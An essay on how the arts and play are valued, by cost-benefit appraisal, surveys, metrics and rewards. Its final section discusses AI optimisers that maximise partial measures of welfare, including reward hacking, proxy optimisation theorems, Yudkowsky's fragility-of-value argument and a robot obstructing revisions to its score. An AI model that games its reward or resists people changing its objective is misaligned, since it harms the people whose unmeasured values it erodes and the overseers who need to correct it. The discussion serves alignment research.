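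The Green Book doesn't claim to measure intrinsic value in this sense, because it counts only effects on people's wellbeing. Yet existence value doesn't fit easily into that approach. A woman who pays to keep a museum open for children not yet born may do so because she thinks it right, even if it leaves her no better off. Adding her £11.95 to the benefits treats it as a gain in her welfare.

DCMS tried to check whether such things affect people's life satisfaction. It asked more than 10,000 people about their lives and about closures of cultural sites, and found that the closure of sites they hadn't visited had no detectable effect. DCMS is right not to treat this as evidence that closures do no harm. At £15,900 a point, a loss worth £11.95 a year would lower someone's life satisfaction by less than a thousandth of a point, which is far too little for a survey of that size to detect.

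So existence value measures how attached people are to a thing, but it also depends on what they can afford and how the researchers word the question. That attachment is some evidence of intrinsic value, just as the residents' love of making music is. But if twice as many people heard of the museum, its existence value might well double without the museum becoming twice as good.

### Whether to name a price at all

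Elizabeth Anderson, who thought it foolish to rank all works of art, thinks pricing them misunderstands how people value them. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues, like Scanlon, that we should value different things in different ways. A price suits things we merely use, such as a kettle, because we are happy to swap them for something that works better. Asking what someone would pay for a painting treats it as another purchase.

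Anderson also objects that these surveys treat people as shoppers when they should be acting as citizens. At a public meeting, a resident can argue that the museum belongs to everyone and change other people's minds. In a survey she can only give a figure, which counts the same however carefully she has thought about it. Many people who offered nothing for the Natural History Museum said that the government or corporate sponsors should pay, or that it should charge for admission. In the experiment about closing galleries, lack of interest was the least common reason for offering nothing. Someone who believes strongly in public funding may therefore put down £0, the same as someone who would be happy to see the museum close.

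The philosopher Michael Sandel worries that putting a price on a good changes it. One of his examples in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) is the free Shakespeare in New York's Central Park, where people queue for tickets. Some began paying others up to $125 a ticket to queue in their place. Sandel thinks this defeats the purpose of the performances, which the city offers as a gift to all its people.

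That is a good objection to selling the tickets, but not to estimating what a performance is worth. The Natural History Museum stayed free while researchers asked people what they would pay for it, and the answers could help keep it free.

Sandel's *Justice* (2009) gives another example, which is more relevant to surveys. In the 1930s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike asked young people on government relief how much they would have to be paid to suffer various things. On average, they wanted $57,000 to lose a little toe, $100,000 to eat a live earthworm and $300,000 to spend the rest of their lives on a farm in Kansas. Thorndike concluded that anything people want or dislike exists in some amount and can be measured. Sandel doubts this, and thinks such absurd prices suggest that the things cannot be measured on a single scale. The prices may only show that people are bad at answering strange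 questions, but that would also be a problem for a council that relies on surveys.

Economists reply that a good without a price tends to count as zero, so refusing to name one doesn't protect it. Sagger and Bezzano say this often happens to culture, particularly when the decision is about something else, such as transport. Suppose planners have a figure for the minutes a new road would save but none for the chapel in its way. The chapel is then more likely to be demolished, even though its admirers may feel that a price would insult it. The Green Book similarly argues that an appraisal that puts no value on small risks of death treats safety as worthless.

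This reply is strong when officials decide by adding up monetary values, but they don't always decide that way. The Green Book says that national security is generally impossible to express in money, and nobody concludes from this that the army is worthless. Governments first decide what they want from defence and then look for the cheapest way to get it. They could treat museums the same way. They seldom do, and the reason may have less to do with the nature of art than with how much influence its supporters have.

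The Green Book also tells officials not to rely on the total alone, but to describe the benefits they can't price alongside those they can. A project may still be worth funding even if its priced benefits are smaller than its costs. The guide says officials should use ratios of benefits to costs only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective. A council that follows it could use the ratios to choose between two music rooms, but shouldn't reject a music room just because a clinic has a better ratio. However, the guide acknowledges that people tend to reduce an appraisal to a comparison of ratios, and readers can easily overlook a written description of the joy of singing when there is a number next to it.

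A *switching value* is the amount that unpriced benefits would have to be worth to change a decision, and calculating it makes those benefits harder to ignore. Suppose officials can put a price on £140,000 of benefits from the £200,000 music room. The remaining benefits would then have to be worth at least £60,000, or £3 for each of the town's 20,000 adults, to justify the spending. Officials can calculate that figure without a survey and without claiming that it measures the value of music. Councillors can hear the choir, argue about it in public and decide whether it is worth £3 a head, and residents who think they got it wrong can vote them out.

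## What scoring and rewards do to activities done for their own sake

Suppose the councillors decide that the choir is worth £3 a head and pay for the music room. They will want to know whether they were right, so an officer asks the choir for monthly attendance figures and makes next year's grant depend on them. The choirmaster then has a reason to pick songs that draw a crowd and drop the difficult motet that only a dozen people like. After a few years he might care less about music, even though nobody has asked him to.

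### How a number takes over

C. Thi Nguyen, the philosopher who described striving play, calls this kind of change *value capture*. As Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, defines it, three things have to happen:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. They enter a setting, often an institution, that presents them with an explicit version of those values, which is usually simpler and often a number.
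3. That version, exactly as they found it, comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, expecting museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, and they wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps. They also cancelled dinners when they were behind for the day. The step count was clearer than anything else they cared about, as there was "no Artbit or Friendbit to compete", and Nguyen guesses that they followed it without ever deciding that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

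He tells a sadder story in Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026). A pastor told him that his church kept an internal leaderboard of baptisms, and the pastors became very competitive about it. This pastor noticed that he was writing peppier sermons to raise his numbers and paying less attention to his congregation's spiritual growth.

Nguyen doesn't count every use of a number as value capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy can aim at a daily step count for a few months, then ask whether her body feels better and give up the Fitbit if it doesn't. She is still judging the number by what she wanted in the first place. Nor does he count someone who works for money to support a family. It becomes value capture when the steps or the money are all a person cares about, because she then has nothing to judge them by.

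People can also be captured without noticing. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, a scholar still sincerely says that she cares about truth, but she judges each of her articles by its citations. The choirmaster could likewise keep talking about music while judging every term by the headcount.

People often choose this, which makes it harder to say what is wrong with it. Many buy a Fitbit because they want the numbers to motivate them to exercise. Nguyen argues that people do better with values they have adjusted to their own lives, and that an official measure can't be adjusted because it has to mean the same thing everywhere. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support a family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only local people could say how big it was. An acre is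 the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official, but he can't tell from the acreage how many people the land can feed.

Nguyen had the same trouble with rock climbing. Most new climbers try to work their way up a standard scale of difficulty. When he did this, he felt miserable and inadequate. He then started looking for the most elegant climbs and trying to do them as delicately as he could, and he came home happy.

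Nguyen explicitly presents this as an argument about results. Values that fit people make their lives go better, so even someone who thinks that only welfare matters can accept the argument. It also involves a trade-off. Nguyen thinks a rigid shared target is worth having for vaccination or carbon emissions, where millions of people need to work together, but he finds it much harder to see what anyone gains when everybody adopts the same standard in music.

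### What rankings did to law schools

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happened after *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking American law schools. According to the University of Iowa's Obermann Center (2013), they conducted about 170 interviews with people in legal education and found that schools were changing their services, scholarships and even missions.

Nguyen summarises their findings. Before the rankings, some law schools specialised in scholarship, some in corporate law and some in helping poor communities nearby, so applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. The rankings depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores, and on how many graduates found jobs. Schools that focused on serving their neighbours fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. Most schools eventually gave up their original missions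 and worked on improving their rank.

The deans may have kept their values, since a dean can despise a ranking and still act on it. Nguyen thinks the applicants are a clearer case of value capture. In online discussions, most of them seemed to want to get into the "best" school, by which they meant the highest-ranked. However, people who discuss law schools online may be unusually keen on rankings, and employers look at rankings too, which gives applicants a practical reason to care about them. The study is therefore better evidence that rankings change what institutions do than that they change what people care about.

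Another of his examples is harder to explain by incentives. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and cared a great deal about moving up the list, although a higher place brought no concrete reward. They may have wanted the prestige that the ranking itself had created.

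If councils ranked choirs by attendance per pound, a choir for people with dementia would rank near the bottom. Its leader would then have to choose, as the deans did, between serving the people the choir was meant for and recruiting others who would raise its ranking.

### Why people enjoy points in games

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen considers why people love scores in games if scores do so much harm elsewhere. Becca Rothfeld, in a *Washington Post* review quoted by Penguin Random House, describes the book as an attempt to explain why the constraints of scoring are "so liberating" in games and "so deadening" in institutions.

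Crudeness can't be the only problem with official measures. In the Tanner Humanities Center podcast *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, Nguyen points out that a board game may give you one point for each cow and two for each gold piece, and nobody complains that the score leaves out what is good about cows.

Part of Nguyen's explanation is a distinction he learned from his teacher Barbara Herman. When you invite friends over for cards, your *goal* is to win, but your *purpose* is to have fun. You have to pursue the goal to achieve the purpose, since cards are dull if nobody is trying, but you can lose every hand and still have fun. Nguyen climbs partly to clear his mind, and that can work even on a day when he doesn't reach the top of any climb.

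A game's score measures only how well players achieve the game's goal, not whether playing was worthwhile, and players usually know this. Friends don't add up their points to decide whether it was worth meeting. But officials collect attendance figures to find out whether a choir is achieving its purpose, so those figures are much easier to confuse with the purpose.

Nguyen puts more weight on players' freedom to leave. If you don't like poker, you can play chess or change the rules at home, but a student can't opt out of having her grades averaged. The Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), a report of one of his talks, gives this as the main difference between the two kinds of scoring.

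Being voluntary can't be the whole explanation, because anyone can take off a Fitbit, Nguyen's leading example of value capture. Someone who plays online chess every night to protect her rating, long after she stopped enjoying it, is also free to stop. Neither case has a built-in end. A card night finishes, and the friends can ask each other whether they had a good time, whereas a Fitbit resets to zero at midnight and starts again. Nguyen thinks being voluntary matters more to play than being temporary, but for scores, being temporary may matter at least as much.

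### Gold stars for drawing

Psychologists have tested whether rewards spoil activities that people enjoy. They call the wish to do an activity for its own sake *intrinsic motivation*. The review *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* quotes an early definition of it as performing a task with "no apparent rewards except the activity itself". Intrinsic motivation is a fact about a person and differs from intrinsic value. Someone could have plenty of intrinsic motivation to count blades of grass, whether or not the counting has any value.

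Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the best-known experiment in 1973. They put out felt-tip pens at a nursery school at Stanford University, watched from behind a one-way mirror, and selected children who chose to draw a lot. Each of the 51 children then drew pictures for a visitor. The researchers had promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. Others received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out again during free play, with no prizes offered.

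| Group | Share of free-play time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Promised a certificate | 8.6% |
| Given a certificate as a surprise | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 16.7% |

The children who had drawn for a promised certificate now drew about half as much as the others. Judges also gave lower ratings to the pictures these children had drawn for the visitor.

The children who got the same gold star as a surprise lost no interest, so receiving a prize can't have been the problem. Lepper and his colleagues explained the result by *overjustification*. A child who draws to get a prize may conclude that the prize is why she draws, and when there is no prize she has no reason to draw. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan think instead that people enjoy an activity less when they feel someone is using a reward to control them. On that view, praise can do good, because people learn from it that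 they are getting better at something.

Twenty-six years later, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies. Their main measure was how long people carried on with an activity when they were free to do something else. They reported the difference between rewarded and unrewarded people in standard deviations:

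| What people had to do for the reward | Effect on time freely spent |
|---|---|
| Take part | −0.40 |
| Finish the task | −0.36 |
| Do it well | −0.28 |

If the times follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 means that about 66 per cent of unrewarded people carried on for longer than the average rewarded person. This is moderate, and much smaller than the halving in the nursery school. Rewards for taking part or finishing had even smaller effects on how interesting people said the activity was (−0.15 and −0.17). Praise increased reported interest by 0.31. Prizes and money tended to do more harm to children than to university students.

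Judy Cameron and David Pierce had combined many of the same studies in 1994 and decided that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. They joined Robert Eisenberger in criticising the new analysis, and have argued that rewards increase interest in tasks that people find dull. Surprisingly, Lepper and two colleagues also criticised the analysis, objecting to averaging the studies at all. Many researchers had set out to find conditions in which the effect appears and others in which it vanishes, so the average depends on which conditions they chose. Deci, Koestner and Ryan answered both groups in an article called *The undermining effect is a reality after all*.

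The two sides disagree less than that title suggests. Even the sceptics found that when people are promised a prize just for doing something they already like, however badly they do it, they tend to do less of it once the prizes stop. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how often real rewards are given on those terms. Many aren't, since few people get paid regardless of how well they work.

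Some individual results have also been hard to reproduce. In 1971, Deci found that students lost interest in puzzles after he paid them. When other researchers repeated his experiment with 24 students, both groups spent less time on the puzzles as the study went on, and individual students varied too much for the results to support his conclusion. That sample is too small to refute a finding from 128 studies, but the original experiments were also small.

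The timing of a reward may matter too. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* describes research by Woolley and colleagues, who found that paying people a bonus immediately after a task increased their intrinsic motivation, compared with paying them later or not at all. Overjustification doesn't easily explain this, because an immediate bonus should be at least as obvious a reason for doing the task as a delayed one. Perhaps people come to associate a quick reward with the activity itself, just as a drink with other singers afterwards can become part of what someone likes about choir rehearsals.

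We can't reliably predict from these findings how a grant will affect a choir. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, virtually all the experiments in the main meta-analyses used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing. A tenor who has sung for thirty years knows why he sings, and a reward is less likely to change his reasons than a four-year-old's. Many professional musicians have been paid throughout their careers and still play for pleasure on their days off.

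### Counting without prizes

The choir's officer only counts the singers and offers them no money, but counting alone can make an activity less enjoyable. Jordan Etkin, who studies consumers at Duke University, tested this in six experiments, reported in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016). People did things like colouring in shapes, walking or reading, and some of them could see how much they had done. Those who could tended to do more but enjoy it less, and they could be less inclined to carry on afterwards. Etkin argues that counting draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel like work.

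An officer who looked only at the output would have missed this and thought the pedometers were a success, because the walkers' step counts went up.

Even thinking about leisure in terms of output may make it less enjoyable. In one of the four studies in *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment* (2021), Gabriela Tonietto and three colleagues asked 199 students how far they agreed that leisure is a waste of time. The more the students agreed, the less they enjoyed their free time, and the more depression, anxiety and stress they reported. But this doesn't show that the belief reduced their enjoyment, since someone who is depressed enjoys most things less and may well conclude that they are a waste of time.

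In another, more informative study, the researchers asked 302 people a few days after Halloween what they had done and how much they had enjoyed it. People who thought leisure was wasteful enjoyed things like parties less, but not things like taking their children trick-or-treating, which also fulfilled a responsibility. If low spirits were the cause, they would presumably have reduced enjoyment of both. The result suggests that this belief most reduces enjoyment of activities that people do only for their own sake, though people's memories of a party are a rough guide to how much they enjoyed it.

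### Pleasures that people get by forgetting them

Philosophers suspected something similar long before anyone ran an experiment. John Stuart Mill wrote in his autobiography, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." Henry Sidgwick, another Victorian utilitarian, named the paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He wrote that creative work gives artists intense pleasures, but that "in order to get them, one must forget them".

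Sidgwick also used games as an example, and came very close to Nguyen's idea of striving play. He observed that an ordinary player has no desire to win before the game starts. She wants the excitement of the struggle, but to enjoy it fully she needs "a transient desire to win". Games are a rather clever solution to the paradox because they have players aim at winning, which lets them get an enjoyment they would miss if they aimed at it directly.

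The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made the stronger claim in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that some states are *essentially by-products*, which people can reach only while trying to do something else. You can't become spontaneous by trying to be spontaneous, and an insomniac who concentrates on falling asleep will stay awake. People can often bring about such states indirectly, as when the insomniac takes a pill or reads something boring.

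Only some of what a choir does for its members is a by-product in Elster's sense. Deep breathing probably does the same for a singer's lungs whatever she is thinking about, so that benefit doesn't qualify. Absorption in the music does, because a singer can't be absorbed while she keeps checking whether she is. Friendship falls somewhere in between, since people do join choirs to meet people, but someone who values the other altos only as a cure for loneliness hasn't really made friends with them.

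The council itself can still aim at these benefits. It can fund a choir purely to reduce loneliness, as long as the singers are thinking about the singing. This works less well if the council has to tell them what the money is for. Elster discusses Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that juries may or may not help the people on trial but certainly educate the jurors. Elster replies that jurors learn from a trial only because they believe its outcome matters. If a judge told them that the trial was for their own education, they would stop taking it seriously and learn much less. Similarly, a council that puts up posters saying "Sing your way to lower blood pressure" may attract people who spend the rehearsal wondering whether it is working.

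### An efficient reason to count less

Someone who ranks activities by efficiency can accept all of this. Suppose the music room provides 8,000 hours of singing. Publishing attendance figures raises that to 8,800 hours, but people get a fifth less out of each hour. The total benefit then equals that of 7,040 of the original hours (8,800 × 0.8), 12 per cent less than before. Someone who wants the greatest benefit for the money would therefore stop publishing the figures, and would also save the cost of collecting them.

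To discover that, though, the council would have to measure something. The nursery school experiment suggests how. Lepper and his colleagues measured the children's interest carefully, but they watched from behind a mirror and didn't reward anyone for the result. Measurement seems to do damage when people know the score and have a reason to raise it. A council shouldn't observe its choirs secretly, but it could survey a few of them every five years without tying grants to the results or showing them to the choirmasters.

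This evidence bears on how to treat activities that people enjoy, but it can't show whether those activities are good for their own sake. If paying people to gossip made them enjoy it less, nobody would conclude that gossip has intrinsic value. And if gold stars had made the children love drawing more, drawing would have been no less worthwhile. Someone who thinks that art is good only because it gives people pleasure could accept the same experimental results, and would have reason to withhold the gold stars because they reduce that pleasure.

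In the podcast about his book, Nguyen recalls a doctor telling him that joy is important because it lowers your blood pressure. Nguyen replied that joy was surely the point of having a long life. He may be right, but his claim is about what is good for its own sake, and it needs philosophical arguments because no experiment on rewards could establish it.

### Scores that people are glad to have

Connor, a listener from Connecticut, told Science Friday that after one of his dogs died, he started taking the younger one hiking on the Appalachian Trail once or twice a week to help her. When he realised they could reach 300 miles that year, he made a spreadsheet and became "absolutely obsessed" with it. He says it changed his relationship with his dog. Nguyen called this an ideal case, because the score drew Connor further into something he already loved and he could tell it was making his life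 better.

A score can also help people begin. Someone learning the violin may hate the first two years, and a graded exam can keep her practising until she is good enough to enjoy it. Cameron and Pierce's finding about dull tasks supports this, since she doesn't yet have any enjoyment for a reward to reduce. The standard scale that made Nguyen miserable suits other climbers very well.

Institutions sometimes need numbers for reasons unrelated to motivation. The Tanner Humanities Center's report of Nguyen's talk says that numbers are often essential for detecting discrimination and preventing corruption. If the council gave its grants to whichever choirs the councillors liked, the money might go mainly to their friends. A count of who uses the music room could show that nobody from the poorest estate ever does. The residents there might have no interest in choirs, or the last bus might leave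 before rehearsals end, and the council would have to ask them which it was.

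## What happens when a machine maximises a partial measure of welfare

When the climbing grades made Nguyen miserable, he noticed and started climbing differently. He could do this because he cared about things the grades didn't record. An *optimiser*, a program that picks whichever option scores highest, has no other basis for choosing unless someone builds one in. If time or money is limited, the program will give up whatever the score leaves out, because that time or money could be spent on raising the score.

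### Sixteen hours

Suppose an app plans how a woman spends her sixteen waking hours. She spends x hours on activities the app records, such as paid work and exercise, and y hours on play. The first hour of either does her more good than the tenth, so let the true value of her day be √x + √y. The app counts the full value of recorded activity but only a third of the value of play, perhaps because its questionnaire includes questions about energy but none about fun, so its measure is √x + (√y)/3.

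Her best day has eight hours of each, because at that point one more hour of either would be worth the same. On the app's measure, though, an extra hour of recorded activity is then worth three times as much as an extra hour of play, so the app moves hours across. It stops when √x is three times √y, which means that x is nine times y:

| Hours recorded | Hours of play | Measured value | True value |
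|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3.77 | 5.66 |
| 11 | 5 | 4.06 | 5.55 |
| 14.4 | 1.6 | 4.22 | 5.06 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

At 14.4 and 1.6, the measure is 12 per cent higher than before, but her day is 11 per cent worse. If the measure had left out play altogether, the app would have given her the day in the last row.

Most of the damage comes late. The first hour that the app moves raises the measure by 0.11 and lowers the true value to her by only 0.01, while the last hour raises the measure by 0.02 and lowers the true value by 0.21.

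If she had started with two recorded hours and fourteen hours of play, the app would have improved her day until she reached eight hours of each, and then made it worse than it was at the start. We can therefore infer little from a measure's good early results about what will happen when a program pushes the measure higher.

The example assumes that work and play can be added up on a common scale. Someone who thinks the two are incommensurable can't say that the day's value fell from 5.66 to 5.06, but she can still object that the app took away 6.4 hours of play without anyone judging the exchange worthwhile.

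### From an example to a theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and a robot's score depends on only some of them. They assume that:

- more of any attribute is better;
- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
- giving up some of one attribute always frees resources for the others;
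- the robot eventually gets the highest score available.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the score leaves out ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those attributes further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

The assumption about resources matters. Singing while you wash up takes no extra time, so an optimiser might leave it alone, but it might cut choir practice, which takes a whole evening.

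Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a program that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of what they see, and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes. Attention is limited, which is modelled by capping the sum of their squares at 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a true value of 20. Suppose the designers score only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, and no attribute can fall below zero. The program then ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a true value of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that whichever two attributes the designers score, true value rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level.

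They also gave conditions under which the harm has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute omitted from the measure must be able to fall far enough.

Later work has shown that this second result covers less than it seems to. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that maximising a simplified measure can be harmful, but that these conditions don't explain when. Suppose we care equally about happiness and beauty, but a program maximises only happiness. In Neth's example, the program always ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Someone who started with 3 units of each is worse off, but someone who started with 2 of each is slightly better off. The loss is limited because beauty can't fall below zero, just as the woman's day can't be worth less than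 4 if the app fills all her hours.

Neth also points out that the conditions rule out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. But a measure can do harm even if there is such a limit.

The app's measure includes play, so the original theorem doesn't strictly apply. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies measures like this one, which include everything people care about but trade some things off at the wrong rates. It proves that for any outcome in which people can't have more of one good without having less of another, some measure that rewards every good gives that outcome the top score. A restaurant program that rewards both meals served and customer satisfaction could therefore serve as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction.

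Such a measure is easy to find for the woman's day. Suppose the app scored her day as x + y/3, where x is hours of recorded activity and y is hours of play. It would give her credit for every hour of play and still remove them all, because each hour would score more as recorded activity. It would do the same with x + 0.99y. That weight on play is almost right, but the measure gives the sixteenth hour of work the same score as the first.

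Cross and colleagues show that such measures exist, but they don't estimate how often training would produce one. Their results therefore give only weak support for predicting disaster, though they are a reason not to rely on a measure just because it mentions play.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Developers often train AI systems on people's choices, but a choice doesn't show whether someone wants a thing for its own sake. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives this example and shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can produce the worst possible result.

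Their model can be applied to a singer who gives one concert a year, which is worth 20 to her. To prepare, she has to spend a week on scales, which she hates (−1). The other fifty weeks are worth 0, so her year is worth 19. A program records that she chooses to practise scales and wrongly scores each week of them as +1. It scores a year with a concert at 21 and a year of nothing but scales at 52, so it schedules scales every week, and her year is worth −52.

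The program schedules scales instead of concerts because concerts are rare and the musician can practise scales at any time. If she could give a concert every month, the program would schedule the concerts. The case is plausible because many of the things people value most are rare and need a lot of dull preparation. A program that learns what people value only from how they spend their time could easily give commuting a high value.

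### A future without boredom

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future not shaped by detailed human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". Human value has many dimensions, he says, and losing just one of them could destroy all value.

His leading example is boredom. He imagines a mind with almost all human values but no desire to avoid repetition. It finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. In another example, a mind values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but not actually doing so, and it turns itself into an experience machine.

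Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily get bored, because boredom isn't a universal value. Evolution happened to give humans a taste for novelty for its own sake. Most possible optimisers would explore only as long as it helped them meet their goals, and then keep repeating the best thing they had found. A machine without this taste for novelty would also have no reason to acquire it.

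Boredom is also hard to specify. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, as summarised by MinibearRex (2013), points out that we don't want to get bored with breathing but do want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game. Changing the shade of the pixels doesn't make it a new game. A rule against repetition would also stop the pianist from playing her prelude every morning.

*Value is Fragile* openly leaves most of the argument to Yudkowsky's earlier posts. Whether omitting one value destroys everything depends on how values combine. In the woman's case the values are added, so a day without play keeps about 70 per cent of its value (4 out of 5.66). If they were multiplied, as √x × √y, a day without play would be worth nothing.

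Multiplication is plausible for consciousness, since a concert that nobody experiences seems to have lost nearly all its value. It is much less plausible for play. A world with love and knowledge but no games would be missing something important, but few people would call it worthless. Losing 30 per cent of the value of every day would still be a serious loss, so defenders of play don't need Yudkowsky's stronger claim.

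### Telling a machine to make people happy

In 2002 Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines that would maximise human happiness. Yudkowsky asked how such a machine would tell whether people were happy. If it counted smiling faces, the most efficient plan would be to fill the universe with tiny smileys. Hibbard and others replied that a machine which confused smileys with happiness would hardly be intelligent.

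In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) partly agrees with both sides of this dispute. He accepts that people can't write down everything they value, and that a program with a badly specified goal will exploit the gaps. He compares this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

On his account, living things mostly avoid the problem because they don't maximise a single score. They evolved many partly independent checks, such as pain, hunger and bitter tastes. This helps explain why value capture in people is seldom complete. For example, someone who cancels dinner to walk another 3,000 steps will still get hungry.

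Heylighen bases his objection to the smiley story on language models, the programs behind current chatbots. They learn from billions of human texts, which contain people's values along with their knowledge. A model that predicts how a person would continue a conversation about happiness is very unlikely to suggest covering the Earth in smileys. He concludes that the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, doesn't apply to these models.

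He is right that a model can take account of many human values without anyone listing them all. A current chatbot will give a sensible answer if asked what is wrong with a life of all work and no play. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), developers also train these systems in several stages with different objectives, rather than on a single score, and limit how much each stage can change the model.

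But it is possible to understand a value without acting on it. The law school deans knew what the rankings left out and still worked on improving their rank. If a company uses a language model to plan people's days and then trains it further on recorded activity, the model may be able to explain why play matters while scheduling less and less of it. Heylighen's argument shows that such a system could take account of play, but whether it does depends on what its developers reward.

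### Better measures and gentler maximising

If the trouble comes from a poor measure, the obvious response is to improve it. This works well in the woman's case. Raising the weight on play from a third to two thirds gives her about 4.9 hours of play and reduces her loss of true value from 0.60 to 0.11. Benchmarks of human flourishing are similar attempts to improve the measure by counting more kinds of good.

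Programs can also help to repair a measure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that starts with a flawed score and corrects it using preferences about how a program behaves. In a small grid-based test world, the program eventually did nearly as well as possible, even when the original score broke one of the method's assumptions, though the method then needed more feedback. This is encouraging, but researchers can measure success in a grid world because they know the true score, and nobody has such a score for an afternoon of play.

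A measure that is right most of the time may not be enough either. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. A measure agrees exactly with human judgement on three of them but gives its highest score to the fourth, so an optimiser would choose that setting and the trains would crash. A measure guaranteed to be close to the truth in every possible situation would rule out the worst results, but *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, suggests it is unlikely that anyone could check this in practice.

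Another approach is to maximise less. A *quantiliser* picks at random from the options that score best, such as the top 1 per cent. Suppose the measure wrongly gives the top score to one disastrous option out of a million. An optimiser is certain to choose it, while a quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so.

Quantilising would not help the woman with the app. If the app picked at random from the six best-scoring ways to divide her day into whole hours, the true value would average 5.06, the same as when it maximised. Quantilisers protect against rare errors, but the app undervalues play in every option.

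She would do better if the app stopped early. Moving only three hours, to eleven and five, produces about two thirds of the possible rise in the measure with about a sixth of the loss. A rule that she must have at least five hours of play would have the same effect, but whoever writes it must first know that play matters, and roughly how much.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a stricter rule, that a robot should leave unchanged everything its score doesn't cover. The app would then have to make her eight recorded hours better instead of adding more of them. They admit that this is hard to do when nobody has a full list of what to leave alone. They also suggest that people revise the score at regular intervals, adding whatever they now care about most. This works in their model as long as the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and doesn't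 stop them from changing the score. People also have to notice what they are losing, and a town that closed its music room twenty years ago may have few residents who would think of asking for one.

### Competition without a designer

All these remedies assume that someone is in charge of the measure. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how play and art could disappear without anyone choosing a measure at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the scenario "All-Work-And-No-Fun". It runs roughly as follows:

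1. People enjoy jokes, games, art, dancing and sport because a taste for them helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, or at least didn't prevent it.
2. Future minds may live under different conditions. If they run on computers, for example, they could copy themselves almost instantly.
3. Their numbers would then grow faster than the economy, until most of them had barely enough to keep going.
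4. Minds that spent resources on play would have less left for making copies than minds that only worked.
5. So the minds that only worked would take over.

Small differences in growth compound quickly. Suppose a group of workers and a group of players start out equal in size, but the players multiply by 10 per cent less in each round of copying because they spend some of their resources on music and games. After fifty rounds, the players make up about half a per cent of the population, even though nobody has attacked them and there may be more of them than ever.

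Even if the number of players didn't fall, Bostrom thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because the workers would have used up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. That judgment depends on how much it matters to create more good lives. Someone who cares mainly about the people who already exist will be less worried, provided that the workers leave the players alone, which Bostrom doubts.

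A natural objection is that art and play may be useful as display. A peacock's tail shows that he is healthy enough to carry it, and composing a symphony may show off a good mind. Bostrom replies that much display in nature is about attracting mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need to do. They might also have ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources, just as lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches as evidence of wealth. And display needn't be worth having in itself, since it might be ugly rather than beautiful.

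Bostrom doesn't trust markets to protect the players either. The workers might become powerful enough to rob them, and the players' descendants might lose interest in playing. Even if many people wanted a playful future, each might leave others to pay for it. A single country that subsidised play would fall behind countries that didn't. He concludes that, if competition does lead this way, only a *singleton* (a world order with one decision-making power at the top) could stop it. It could tax the workers and subsidise the players.

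Bostrom presents the argument as conditional. He claims only that we have no good reason to be confident that evolution won't take this course. The argument depends mostly on the step about copying, because without copying, people can stay well above subsistence and spend the surplus on choirs, as many societies do now.

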